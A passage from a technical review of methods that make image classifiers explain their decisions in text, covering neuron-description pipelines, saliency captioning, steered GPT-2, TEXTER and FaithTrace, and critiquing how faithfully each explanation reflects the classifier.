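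The middle three rows share one frozen classifier, so they make a better test. Adding both faithfulness goals raised the evidence score from 7.6 to 9.4. That is still very low, and repeated training runs of the complete version varied by more than a point. The share of changed decisions fell slightly, from 92.0% to 91.5%. Rio-Torto and colleagues give no figure for covering a random region of the same size, and if that also changes most decisions, the 91.5% means little.

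The classifier was weak, with an AUC of 65.1 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect classifier scores 100. Training it together with the explanation writer raised its AUC to 67.3, so the explanations did not make it less accurate.

Because the collection of clinicians' sentences is small, the writer is easy to adapt for another audience. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the sentences for lay readers and retrained the writer on them. The reading level of its texts dropped from college to about tenth grade, but the share from which CheXagent could recover the diagnosis also dropped, from 90.5% to 64.4%. CheXagent's training on medical language may explain part of this drop. In one example, though, the plain version replaced "atelectasis or scarring" with "barely visible", so a patient reading it would not learn what the finding was.

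### How misleading text could pass

In both methods, information can bypass the words of the explanation. In CAuSE, the copied head uses GPT-2's scores for its whole vocabulary of about 50,000 words, while the reader sees only the few words that GPT-2 selects. The scores of unselected words can contain all the information the head needs. This resembles leakage in concept bottlenecks, where a concept's score contains information beyond what the concept's name describes.

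The mathematical guarantee behind CAuSE doesn't close this gap. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the aggregated vector becomes identical to c in an idealised case with two neurons. If that held for the full system, the vector would contain everything the encoder had passed on, whether or not it influenced the decision and whatever the sentence said. The proof would then establish that the copied head follows the classifier, but it wouldn't establish that the sentence does.

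WeNLEX generates the image from the embedding's 768 numbers, not from the words, so small differences between embeddings can change the image even if they decode to the same sentence. Suppose the classifier detects pneumonia by a metal marker that one hospital leaves in the corner of its X-rays. The clinicians' sentences never mention the marker, so an explanation that did would score lower on plausibility. But the generated image needs the marker to reproduce the classifier's features. The writer could meet both requirements by producing an embedding that encodes the marker but decodes to an ordinary sentence about a lung opacity. The published results show no sign of this, but nothing in the training would prevent it.

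A stricter version could decode the embedding into words, encode those words with a separate model, and generate the image only from the result. This would remove any differences that never reach the text. The writer might still signal the marker by using "opacity" instead of "shadow", especially if the image network is trained alongside it and can learn the code. An image network trained beforehand on other people's sentences would not have learned such a code, so the writer would have to mention the marker in words the network could already interpret.

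## Describing influential neurons and letting a language model write the sentence

Wojciechowski and colleagues record what happened inside the classifier and have GPT-4 turn the record into prose, so they don't need a text generator trained on human explanations. The record lists the ten neurons (here, convolutional filters) that contributed most to the prediction, with a phrase for the pattern each one responds to and the places in the picture where it was active. The method works with any trained convolutional network and leaves its predictions unchanged.

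### Choosing the neurons

The ten neurons come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced for tracing a decision back to pixels. It starts with the score of the predicted class and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time:

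R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

R_j is the relevance of neuron j in the later layer, and z_ij is the activation of neuron i in the earlier layer times the weight of its connection to j. Each neuron therefore passes its relevance back to the earlier neurons in proportion to what it received from each. According to *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies the method to texts, the relevances in each layer add up to the class score.

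In the façade classifier, the first number in the feature vector contributed 1.8 to the Gothic score. If two earlier neurons contributed 0.6 and 0.3 to that number's value of 0.9, their shares of the 1.8 are 1.2 and 0.6.

The third number also receives relevance, although it doesn't affect the choice between Gothic and Baroque. Calculating relevance for both classes and subtracting one result from the other would remove it from the list, but the pipeline runs the calculation only for the predicted class.

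### Giving a neuron a name

The phrases come from MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues presented in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). MILAN finds the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly and marks the regions where the neuron is active. A captioning network then proposes 50 phrases describing what those regions have in common. The network was trained on people's descriptions of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, with three descriptions per neuron.

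MILAN picks the phrase d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d),

where E is the set of marked regions, p(d | E) the probability that a person would describe them with d, and p(d) the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. The second term penalises phrases that fit almost everything. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 10% for these regions and 5% in general, while "patches of grass near animals" has 8% and 0.05%. With these invented figures, "animals" scores −1.70 and the longer phrase −1.01, so MILAN chooses the longer one.

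An experiment in the same paper shows that the phrases can be useful. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs from ten classes, with the correct class name written in a corner of half the photographs. In the test photographs, the written name was random and usually wrong, and the classifier's accuracy was 58.8%. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points, whereas deleting neurons without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point.

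But MILAN also gave the description "noodle dishes" to a neuron that responds to brass instruments, among other things, and "similar color patterns" to one that people described as "sea life". Hernandez and colleagues call the descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

### The lakeside record

To record positions, the program divides each neuron's activation map into a three-by-three grid and lists every cell where the activation exceeds half of the map's maximum. It then merges cells into larger areas. If more than six of the nine cells are active, it records only "entire image". The "lower half" means the middle and bottom rows, which make up two thirds of the picture, and the "upper half" also includes the middle row.

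The prompt for GPT-4 contains one worked example, a record for the class "lakeside". Its ten phrases are nature, the sky, red and white coloured objects, the ocean, animal heads, the colour red, white backgrounds, grass, dogs and guinea pig, and the colour green. The entry for the ocean lists its positions as left, right and bottom.

Wojciechowski and colleagues wrote the model answer by hand. In the part they print, they attribute the classification to nature and the ocean at the left, right and bottom, then to grass and the colour green, whose positions they also give. They don't mention the animals, because they instruct GPT-4 to leave out anything that doesn't fit the class and never to mention having done so.

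GPT-4's explanation for another lakeside photograph lists water in the lower half and the bottom-right corner, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, walkways at the bottom, and "items with straight features" at the left and bottom. The grammar is perfect, but a person would more likely say that there is water in front and mountains behind, and would not mention straight features.

The explanation for a photograph of a coral reef shows how many sources a single text can have:

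| Part of the text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "Coral reef" | The classifier's prediction |
| The choice of neurons | Relevance scores computed from the classifier, minus whatever GPT-4 left out |
| "Aquatic life", "similar color patterns" | MILAN, from the training images that excite the neurons |
| "At the bottom, left, and right" | The classifier's activation maps, rounded to the grid |
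| The remark that such patterns are common in coral reefs | GPT-4 |

"Similar color patterns" is the same vague phrase that MILAN gave to the "sea life" neuron in a different network. The neuron in this classifier may also respond to sea creatures. If so, GPT-4 invented a justification for a poor description. In another example, the record for a volcano included a gusher of water, and GPT-4 added that this "could be interpreted as lava", although nothing in the classifier corresponds to that remark.

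### Ratings and interventions

Wojciechowski and colleagues compared the pipeline with an image captioner and with NLX-GPT, the merged model that answers and explains in one text. Ten annotators, five of them with publications on explainable AI, each rated 30 explanations from 1 to 5. In separate intervention tests, people used the explanations to alter the image or the network:

| Measure | Captioner | NLX-GPT | Pipeline |
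|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 2.03 | 2.21 | 3.00 |
| Overall quality, experts | 2.12 | 2.40 | 3.46 |
| Overall quality, non-experts | 1.94 | 2.02 | 2.54 |
| Convincing | 2.08 | 2.25 | 3.07 |
| Easy to understand | 4.32 | 3.65 | 3.71 |
| Decisions changed by covering the regions named | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| Decisions changed by covering everything else | 80% | 84% | 66% |
| Decisions changed by switching off neurons chosen by readers | 20% | 19% | 66% |

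The pipeline's lead in overall quality is statistically significant, but the non-experts, for whom text explanations are mainly intended, rated it below the middle of the scale. The two baselines were also weak, because neither receives any information about the classifier. For a picture that the classifier labelled "cradle", NLX-GPT explained why there was a bathroom and the captioner described a guitar case, so readers would naturally find these texts unconvincing as explanations of the label.

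In the covering test, people read an explanation and placed white rectangles over the parts of the picture it gave as reasons, covering up to half of the picture. The pipeline's texts name more things than a short caption and state their positions, so readers may have covered larger areas. Wojciechowski and colleagues give no figures for the area covered or for covering random areas of the same size. When readers left only the named parts visible, the decision still changed in 66% of cases. The explanations evidently leave out much of what the classifier needs, although the white rectangles may themselves cause some of the changes.

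The classifier, a ResNet18, labelled only 41.4% of the validation images correctly, far fewer than the ResNet-50 used in Label-free CBM. Wojciechowski and colleagues say high accuracy was not the goal of their study. But a weak classifier's answers may have lower confidence, so smaller disturbances would change them. The percentages might be lower for a better network.

In the last test, readers read an explanation and then chose up to five neurons from a list, which the researchers switched off. The list described each neuron with MILAN's phrases, which the pipeline also uses to build its explanations. Readers who had seen "water" and "walkways" in an explanation could therefore look for those words in the list, while those who had read "a view of a mountain range" had to guess which entries were relevant.

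The result shows that relevance propagation finds neurons that matter and that GPT-4's text preserves enough of the record to identify them, but not that the phrases are correct. Suppose MILAN had labelled the ocean neuron "noodle dishes" and GPT-4 had kept the phrase. Readers would find "noodle dishes" in the list, and switching off the neuron would have the same effect. A test of the phrases would have to identify the neurons another way, such as by asking readers which of several new photographs should activate the neuron that the text describes.

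### What the rewriting step changes

Wojciechowski and colleagues also had non-experts compare GPT-4's texts with the records, without seeing the pictures. The annotators found added information in 8% of the texts and omissions of important information in 44%. They judged the merging of positions correct in 82% and the text acceptable overall in 58%. With Llama 3 70B in place of GPT-4, additions rose to 46% and omissions to 64%, but the share of acceptable texts remained 58%, so overall acceptance is a poor guide to how much a language model has made up.

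Many omissions are intentional, since the prompt asks for a short, readable summary. The rule to leave out whatever doesn't fit the class is more serious. Wojciechowski and colleagues illustrate it with "animal heads" for the class "dentist". If a neuron for animal heads helped lead a classifier to label a photograph "dentist", an engineer would want to know. GPT-4 would remove this reason because it sounds wrong, making the decision seem more sensible than it was.

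In the façade example, a neuron for grey skies would be near the top of the record for a Gothic church. GPT-4 might keep it, because the prompt allows indirect connections through shape, colour or texture. If GPT-4 dropped the sky neuron and kept a less influential one for arches, the explanation would omit the shortcut.

MILAN makes mistakes, and a phrase that doesn't fit the class is often wrong, so the rule to remove such phrases can make the text more accurate. But GPT-4 receives only the phrases, so it can't distinguish a mislabelled neuron from a strange but real influence. A newer language model would probably add fewer facts of its own, but it would have the same problem even if it followed the instruction more reliably. The program could instead print the removed phrases below the explanation and let the reader judge them.

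### Writing from a saliency map

Other researchers give a language model a saliency map, or a description of one, instead of information about neurons. In *Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models*, Tursun, Denman and colleagues (2023) cut out the regions highlighted by a Grad-CAM map and had CLIP name the object in each from a list of everyday object classes. A template combined the name with the object's position, size, most salient parts and main colours to form a caption. ChatGPT then answered questions about the network from these captions.

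CLIP supplies the names, so they may not match what the classifier detected. In one picture with two identical objects, CLIP named one "kite" and the other "bird". Tursun and colleagues corrected this caption before giving it to ChatGPT.

In another test, they told ChatGPT that one map came from the network's "tiger cat" output and another from its "bull mastiff" output. The captions identified the object under the cat map as a dog and the object under the dog map as a cat. Someone may have swapped the captions. ChatGPT repeated both, wrote that each map was active on the corresponding object, and concluded that the network could probably tell cats from dogs. The fluent report made the contradiction easy to miss, although anyone who compared the captions with the class names would have seen it.

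*LangXAI*, by Nguyen, Clement and colleagues (2024), passes the photograph and the saliency map directly to GPT-4 Vision, together with the classifier's prediction and the correct label. The researchers compared its explanations with an expert's texts using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. The classification texts scored 0.93, but the comparison used only five samples, and BERTScore, like BLEU, doesn't take the classifier into account. The correct label also gives GPT-4 Vision a strong hint. If the classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, GPT-4 Vision can sensibly explain why people confuse them without any evidence that this classifier did so for the same reason.

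*Integrating Visual XAI and LLMs for Interpretable Medical Image Analysis* (Lor and Lim, 2025) applies the idea to a network that detects 14 chest diseases. It combines three kinds of maps with four language models to generate 1,800 texts for 150 X-rays. Without a map, the language models mostly described how each disease typically looks. With a map, they referred to highlighted regions but often added possible causes and effects of the disease, which an X-ray classifier does not compute.

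Lor and Lim evaluated readability, length and how often the texts named a disease, but not whether the texts agreed with the maps. They counted longer texts as better, and the combination they recommend averages almost 1,700 words per X-ray, whereas Miller found that people give one or two causes when they explain something.

The methods differ most in who or what decides what is in the important region:

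| Information | Neuron pipeline | Heatmap captioning | LangXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | Classifier | Classifier | Classifier |
| Where the evidence is | Classifier | Classifier | Classifier |
| What the evidence is | Images that excite the classifier's neurons, described by MILAN | CLIP | GPT-4 Vision |
| Which reasons reach the reader | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 Vision |

A saliency map doesn't show whether shape, colour or texture mattered, so the language model has to supply that itself. For the turtle labelled "volcano", GPT-4 Vision might mention either the dark, rough shell or the red glow. The neuron pipeline can at least look up which training images activate the neurons involved, so its reasons depend more on the classifier, provided the phrases describing those neurons are right.

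### How reliable the phrases are

MILAN bases its phrase on a neuron's 15 strongest responses, but the neuron may be only moderately active in the photograph that needs explaining. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues therefore tested descriptions on the full range of activations in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). They calculated the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across ImageNet's validation images. A perfect description would have a correlation of 1, and a useless one would have a correlation of 0.

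In an automated comparison on a ResNet-50, MILAN had an average correlation of 0.09, the lowest of eight methods that give each neuron a single concept. The best, Linear Explanations, reached 0.24. In a follow-up study, crowdworkers judged which images contained the concepts. Linear Explanations did best of the five methods tested, averaging 0.19 over two networks. Crowdworkers make mistakes, which lowers the correlations, but even the best phrases describe only a small part of what these neurons do. Methods that use large language models to write detailed descriptions did worse than Linear Explanations, partly because their descriptions were too specific to the neurons' strongest responses.

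This may explain the "dogs and guinea pig" neuron in the lakeside record. The neuron may respond most strongly to dogs and more weakly to some feature of the shore. The record would then correctly identify the neuron as influential but misdescribe what it had detected.

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Hernandez and colleagues, for example, found a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. Linear Explanations can describe such a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Allowing several concepts raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.35 on a vision transformer, but the resulting descriptions look more like regressions than sentences.

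Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a chosen concept can fall short of the best one available. If a method picks from a list C by testing n randomly drawn images, and similarity means the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, then with probability 1 − δ the choice is at most 2r worse than the best concept in the list, where

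r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and a probability of 95%, r is about 0.023. The chosen concept's rate of agreement with the neuron would therefore be at most 4.6 percentage points below that of the best concept. The guarantee requires a finite list, so it does not directly cover MILAN's freely composed phrases. It also doesn't help if the right concept is missing from the list.

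Agreement can overstate how well a rare concept describes a neuron. In one of the paper's simulations, the neuron is active for 5% of images and the concept occurs in 0.1%. The two agree on 95.1% of images, mostly because the neuron is usually inactive and the concept is usually absent, but only 1.8% of the images that activate the neuron contain the concept. Measures that detect this mismatch need more data because they ignore the many images that neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept.

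Yan and colleagues also repeat the identification on resampled sets of images and report a set of candidate concepts that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. A language model could use such a set to write "lung opacity or a hospital's marking" instead of naming only one, which would give a doctor useful information about the uncertainty.

### Describing sparse features by switching them on

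Another way to handle neurons with several meanings is to train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal values as a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and the aim is for each to have a single meaning. The features still need names, and describing them from the images that activate them most can confuse an object with its surroundings.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, describe features without using the images that activate them most strongly. They give a vision–language model a blank white picture, add one feature to the internal values of its image encoder, and ask the model to describe the picture. For one feature, the most strongly activating images had led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Adding the feature to the blank picture's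 internal values produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with dark berries and no bird.

The researchers then examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. When the explainer received the strongest images with heat maps laid over them, it described a background feature as an animal in 125 cases. Covering the inactive parts of the images reduced this to about 20, and the blank-picture method produced no such errors. The rate among all features is probably lower, because these 300 were chosen for their large differences.

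The blank-picture method did worse on another test, which generated new pictures from each description and checked whether they activated the feature more than random photographs did. For the Gemma 3 encoder, pictures generated from its descriptions did so 68% of the time, compared with 79% for descriptions based on heat maps. Combining both methods raised this to 84%, but the combination still described 116 of the 300 background features as animals. A method can therefore score well on this test and still misname features systematically.

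Test data for such features are also limited. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points to a set of realistic bird images with single attributes swapped, but that set was designed for concept bottleneck models. Ferrando and colleagues' method also needs an image encoder that already feeds a language model. A ResNet18 trained only to output class scores has no such connection, so its features would first have to be translated into a form a language model can use.

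## Matching text to the classifier's own features

A classifier trained only on labelled photographs has no language model, but each of its classes has a name and a list of weights. Sammani and Deligiannis use these pairs to train a network that can turn any sentence into a vector, which a program can then compare with an image's feature vector. The method is called "zero-shot" because it needs no example explanations.

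### Forerunners from 2023

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, connected classifiers to text through CLIP, which already gives pictures and phrases comparable vectors. They ran ImageNet's training photographs through both a classifier and CLIP. They then fitted a matrix A and a vector b that predict CLIP's vector e for a picture from the classifier's feature vector f, by minimising the average of

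‖Af + b − e‖².

The cosine similarity between Af + b and CLIP's vector for a phrase such as "red food" then measures how well the phrase fits what the classifier detected. It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

They kept the translation this simple to change the content of the features as little as possible. Their results suggest that the translation mostly preserves the information in a network's features. Vision transformers trained without labels sorted ImageNet photographs into 17 broad groups, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy, using only the groups' names. But most networks did hardly better than chance at naming digits, so the translation didn't simply give them CLIP's abilities.

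*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) feeds a classifier's features to a language model instead of comparing them with phrases. A small network, trained on 14 million captioned pictures, translates the features into input for the language model. The language model writes 1,000 sentences about each picture, and a program counts the words to produce a word cloud rather than a sentence. The counting is meant to filter out words that the language model invents only occasionally.

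Most of their tests checked whether the words fitted the picture, but one experiment also involved the classifier's decisions. They trained a classifier on Waterbirds, a dataset whose training photographs show waterbirds on water, and found that "water" was more prominent than "bird" in the word cloud for the waterbird class. They then selected the training pictures whose most frequent word was not "bird", masked the region belonging to that word, and trained the classifier further on the masked pictures. Accuracy on the hardest group of test pictures rose from 89.8% to 95.6%, compared with 91.7% after random masking. An older method that masks every training picture reached 95.2%, so the main benefit of using the words was that only about a quarter of the pictures needed masking.

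*Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words* (2023) starts from the class weights instead of a picture. Its classifier is a logistic regression over vectors from a frozen model, in a space where words have vectors too. A further regression approximates the class weights w as a weighted sum of word vectors:

w ≈ a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + …

As far as the approximation holds, a word with a large coefficient describes something that raises the classifier's score. But the list of words describes the classifier as a whole, so it is the same for every image.

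### From class names to class weights

Sammani and Deligiannis avoid CLIP for the central step. Their text encoder has only ever processed text. It turns "an image of a tench" into a vector, and a small network learns to turn that vector into the classifier's own weights for "tench". This is the opposite direction from U-F²-CBM, which moves the feature vector into the text encoder's space. If wᵢ is the true weight vector for class i and ŵᵢ the one produced from its name, training minimises

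L = Σ (1 − ŵᵢ · wᵢ / (‖ŵᵢ‖ ‖wᵢ‖)).

Each term is one minus a cosine similarity, so it is zero when the two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. The classifier doesn't change, and training takes about ten seconds.

An ImageNet classifier provides only 1,000 examples to learn from, one for each class. To test whether the network could handle text it had not seen, Sammani and Deligiannis trained it on 900 classes and had it produce weights for the other 100 from their names. Choosing among all 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 with these weights correctly classified 33.3% of the pictures from the 100 new classes, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The vision transformer ViT-B/32 managed only 2.7%, or 33.5% when it chose among just the new classes. The network evidently produces roughly the right weights for a new name, but for some classifiers they are not precise enough for the new class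 to outscore the classes whose true weights the network learned from.

This test used class names, but explanations consist of sentences about parts, colours and surroundings, for which the classifier has no true weights. When the researchers ranked a fixed list of descriptions for a photograph of a tench, the top one for a BEiT transformer was "10 legs". They suggest that the transformer, which cuts pictures into patches, mistook pieces of the fins for legs. The mapping could equally have misplaced "10 legs" among the classifier's features, since it also handled new class names poorly for this transformer (10.8% correct).

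### Steering a language model

To write sentences instead of ranking a list, Sammani and Deligiannis use the smallest version of GPT-2. Its parameters stay frozen, but they attach five adjustable vectors, called a prefix, to each of its attention blocks. The prefix influences which words GPT-2 considers probable. For each photograph, the program works as follows:

1. It starts with a phrase such as "Image shows" and takes the 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-2 considers the most probable continuations.
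2. It turns each of the 512 continued texts into a vector in the classifier's space and computes its cosine similarity to the feature vector f.
3. Softmax converts the similarities into target probabilities qₖ. The program adjusts the prefix to reduce −Σ qₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is GPT-2's own probability for token k. An additional penalty keeps GPT-2 close to what it would have written without the prefix, so that the text stays fluent.
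4. GPT-2 runs again with the adjusted prefix, and the program adds the most probable token to the text.
5. Steps 1 to 4 repeat until the sentence ends or reaches its maximum length of 20.
6. The program produces 20 sentences this way and outputs the one with the highest CLIPScore.

One explanation takes about 35 seconds on a single graphics card, because the prefix has to be adjusted afresh for each photograph.

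The results are full sentences, and some are good. The text for a king snake mentions the rings on its skin. The text for an apiary mentions "honey bees in the food bee factory at a farm for Honeybee Foods", and the researchers list it among their examples without contextual errors. Among the examples with such errors, the text for a tree frog describes its head as covered by a green lizard. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a newer language model would probably write more smoothly, but the content would still come from the comparison with f.

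An explanation can suggest which features the classifier relies on. The ResNet-50's explanation for a jellyfish mentions glowing, and Sammani and Deligiannis found that most of the training photographs of jellyfish show glowing ones. They conclude that the classifier learned to use the glow as a shortcut. This is plausible given the photographs, but they would have to show the classifier a jellyfish that doesn't glow to find out whether its answer depends on the glow.

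### Scores that leave out the classifier

Sammani and Deligiannis compared their method with four versions of NLX-GPT and Uni-NLX, models trained on example explanations. They used CLIPScore and a second measure that involves the classifier. For the second measure, an image generator, Stable Diffusion, turns the explanation into a picture, and the score is the cosine similarity between the classifier's features for this picture and for the original photograph.

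| Classifier | Measure | Trained writers | Steered GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIPScore | 28.38–28.53 | 30.56 |
| ResNet-50 | Feature cosine | 0.703–0.710 | 0.708 |
| DINOv2 (transformer) | CLIPScore | 28.38–28.53 | 30.15 |
| DINOv2 (transformer) | Feature cosine | 0.354–0.362 | 0.314 |

The program's lead in CLIPScore comes partly from how its sentences are selected. It generates 20 sentences and keeps the one with the highest CLIPScore, whereas each trained text generator produces its text in a single pass. Sammani and Deligiannis chose CLIPScore for this selection because they wanted an unbiased measure, and it differs from the similarity that steers GPT-2. But they also report CLIPScore as a result, so their method is scored on the best of 20 attempts.

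Even without this advantage, CLIPScore could not measure faithfulness here, because the trained writers' scores don't vary with the classifier. If one of their sentences gave the ResNet-50's reasons but not DINOv2's, it would score equally high for both. The selection step can also make an explanation less faithful. If one of the 20 sentences for the turtle labelled "volcano" mentioned lava and another mentioned a shell, the one that fit the photograph better would get the higher CLIPScore, even though the classifier predicted "volcano".

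On the feature cosine, at least one of the trained writers beats the steered GPT-2 for all nine classifiers with published results. The differences are tiny for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and larger for DINOv2. Sammani and Deligiannis object that a cosine ignores vector length and is therefore a poor measure of meaning. Their own method has the same weakness, since it uses cosines both to learn the class weights and to steer GPT-2.

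A better objection is that the measure gives a high score to any text that lets Stable Diffusion generate the right kind of object. NLX-GPT had no information about the ResNet-50, yet it scored 0.703, almost as high as the method that used the ResNet-50's features for every word. A description of a typical king snake is enough to produce a picture of a king snake, which activates similar features. The measure therefore provides little evidence of which of those features decided the classification.

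### Why similarity is not influence

The steering loop uses the feature vector but not the predicted class. The feature vector contains whatever the network detected in the photograph, including things that don't affect the result. For example, a classifier might have only two features, the first tracking cushions and the second tracking whiskers. If a photograph of a cat on a large cushion has the feature vector (3, 1) and the class weights for "cat" are (0, 1), the cat score is 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.

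| Text | Vector | Similarity to the features | Cat score after adding the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cushion" | (1, 0) | 0.95 | 1 |
| "whiskers" | (0, 1) | 0.32 | 2 |

If an image shows a cat and a cushion, a method that looks for the most similar text will explain the classifier's "cat" label by citing the cushion, even though only the whiskers affect the cat score and adding more cushion would not change it.

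Text explanations can name an object's surroundings instead of the object itself. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) show a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat" but Text-To-Concept explained with "cushions". For "person", in a photograph of a person in a car, it gave "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel". Sammani and Deligiannis report similar failures of their own method. Its explanation for a pill bottle mentions caffeine and garlic powder, which they trace to jars in the background.

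The same loop, unchanged, also produces captions for everyday photographs. With a ResNet-50 it scores 14.9 on CIDEr, a measure of word overlap with human captions, compared with 14.6 for an earlier captioner based on CLIP. That is impressive for a network trained only to classify, but it shows only that the captions describe the picture, not that they explain the classifier's decision.

The loop has some connection to the decision. Because the predicted class has the highest score, f usually aligns somewhat with that class's weights, so sentences close to f will often concern the class. This is presumably why the sentence about the turtle mentions lava. In the cat example, however, f aligns much more with the cushion than with the cat, and "cat" can still be the predicted class if no other class scores more than 1.

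### TEXTER: isolating the features that count

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto's method, TEXTER, calculates how much each feature contributed to the class score. It then generates a picture that shows only the most important features and finds phrases that match this picture instead of the original photograph.

The contributions come from integrated gradients, a method that increases all the features gradually from zero to their actual values and records how strongly the class score responds along the way. For feature j with the value zⱼ, the contribution is

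sⱼ = zⱼ · (1/M) Σₘ ∂F(m z / M) / ∂zⱼ,

where F is the class score, z the whole list of features and M = 100 the number of steps. If z is the final feature vector and the last layer only multiplies and adds, the response is the same at every step and equals the class weight. The contribution is then simply the feature times its weight. For the cat, this gives 3 × 0 = 0 for the cushion and 1 × 1 = 1 for the whiskers, so TEXTER would choose the whiskers.

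Integrated gradients leave out the rival classes, as layer-wise relevance propagation does in the neuron pipeline, so the third number in the façade example would again count as a reason for "Gothic".

TEXTER selects the six features with the largest contributions. It then optimises an artificial picture over 512 rounds to activate these features as strongly as possible, while keeping some statistical properties of natural images. Yamauchi and colleagues call the result a concept image. They pass it through the classifier, translate its features into CLIP's space with the linear map from Text-To-Concept, and compare them with about 130 phrases. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of these from the class name alone, and a vision–language model writes 30 from the photograph.

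TEXTER outputs the three best-matching phrases, each one to three words long. For the person in the car, it returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

### Tests of the concept images

If a concept image contains the features that drove the decision, the classifier should give it the same label as the photograph. With a ResNet-50, the labels matched for 92% of 1,000 photographs. With a vision transformer, only 11% matched, because single features in a transformer tend to mix several meanings. Adding a sparse autoencoder to separate these meanings raised the transformer's match rate to 99% but lowered the ResNet-50's to 83%.

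Comparing labels is a lenient test, because a picture full of whiskers would be labelled "cat" whether or not the cat in the photograph was recognisable by its whiskers. For the transformer, scores across all classes had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 between photograph and concept image, so the concept images don't reproduce the classifier's full response to the photographs.

Yamauchi and colleagues then used CLIPScore to compare the phrases with the concept images, on the grounds that a comparison with the photographs would reward mere description. In an appendix, they also give the scores for the photographs. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the results were:

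| Phrases chosen by | CLIPScore with the concept image | CLIPScore with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.2306 | 0.3079 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.2309 | 0.3174 |
| TEXTER | 0.2376 | 0.3108 |

Each method does best with the picture it used to choose its phrases. TEXTER's lead in the middle column therefore shows that the matching works, but it can't show that TEXTER's phrases are better explanations.

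Another test in the appendix doesn't depend on the concept images. A segmentation model marks the region of the photograph that a phrase refers to, and the test gradually deletes that region or, separately, inserts it into a blank picture. If the phrase is faithful, the class score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. TEXTER did best for all five classifiers, but for the ResNet-50 its insertion score was 0.490, compared with 0.482 for random phrases. The gap was larger for a ResNet-50 trained without labels, at 0.549 against 0.508.

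These photographs often contained several objects, and the list of phrases covered all the classes predicted for a photograph. A method could therefore score better by choosing phrases that fit the class being explained, such as "hair" instead of "dashboard" for a person, without identifying which parts of the person had mattered. That would still be better than citing the steering wheel. Like saliency maps, the deletion test also cannot distinguish between two descriptions of the same region.

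The list of phrases also limits what TEXTER can report. If the façade classifier relies on grey skies, the six most important features may well produce a concept image of clouds. But "grey sky" can only appear in the explanation if one of the two language models has put it on the list. The prompts cover backgrounds as well as objects, so the vision–language model might include it. If the phrase is missing, TEXTER will return the closest phrases available, perhaps about stone.

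### FaithTrace: measuring the effect on the score

Yamauchi and colleagues found a weakness in their own method, TEXTER. It still chooses phrases by similarity in CLIP's space, and a concept image can contain elements that played no part in the decision. For a brambling, a type of finch, both Text-To-Concept and TEXTER produced phrases about birdseed and feeding on the ground, which would fit many other birds. FaithTrace, published in 2026, keeps the list of 130 phrases and the linear map but ranks the phrases by their effect on the class score. Its top-ranked phrase for the brambling was "orange mottled plumage".

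The method needs to know what it means to have "more orange plumage" in the classifier's feature space. It takes the direction in which a small change to the feature vector f would most increase the similarity to the phrase:

v = ∂ cos(Af + b, u) / ∂f,

where u is CLIP's vector for the phrase. After shortening or stretching v to length 1, it calculates how fast the class score g rises in this direction:

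influence = ∇g(f) · v / ‖v‖.

This is the directional derivative of the class score. If the last layer is linear, the gradient ∇g(f) is the vector of class weights, so each phrase requires only one dot product.

In the cat example, with a map that leaves vectors unchanged, the direction is (−0.32, 0.95) for "whiskers" and (0.32, −0.95) for "cushion". With class weights of (0, 1), their influences are 0.95 and −0.95, so FaithTrace picks "whiskers". The score for "cushion" is negative, not zero, because a vector becomes more similar to "cushion" by turning away from everything else, including "whiskers".

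To check that the directions correspond to the phrases, Yamauchi and colleagues moved feature vectors far in a phrase's direction and generated images that matched the shifted vectors. "Vibrant blue plumage" produced blue, feathery shapes, and "perched on rock" produced rock-like textures. These are a few selected examples, but they support the translation from phrases to directions.

### A score that serves as method and test

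The researchers also propose the influence as a measure of faithfulness. For the best phrase from each method, on 1,000 photographs and a ResNet-50, they report:

| Phrase chosen by | Average influence | Share of phrases with negative influence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | −0.041 | 85.5% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% |

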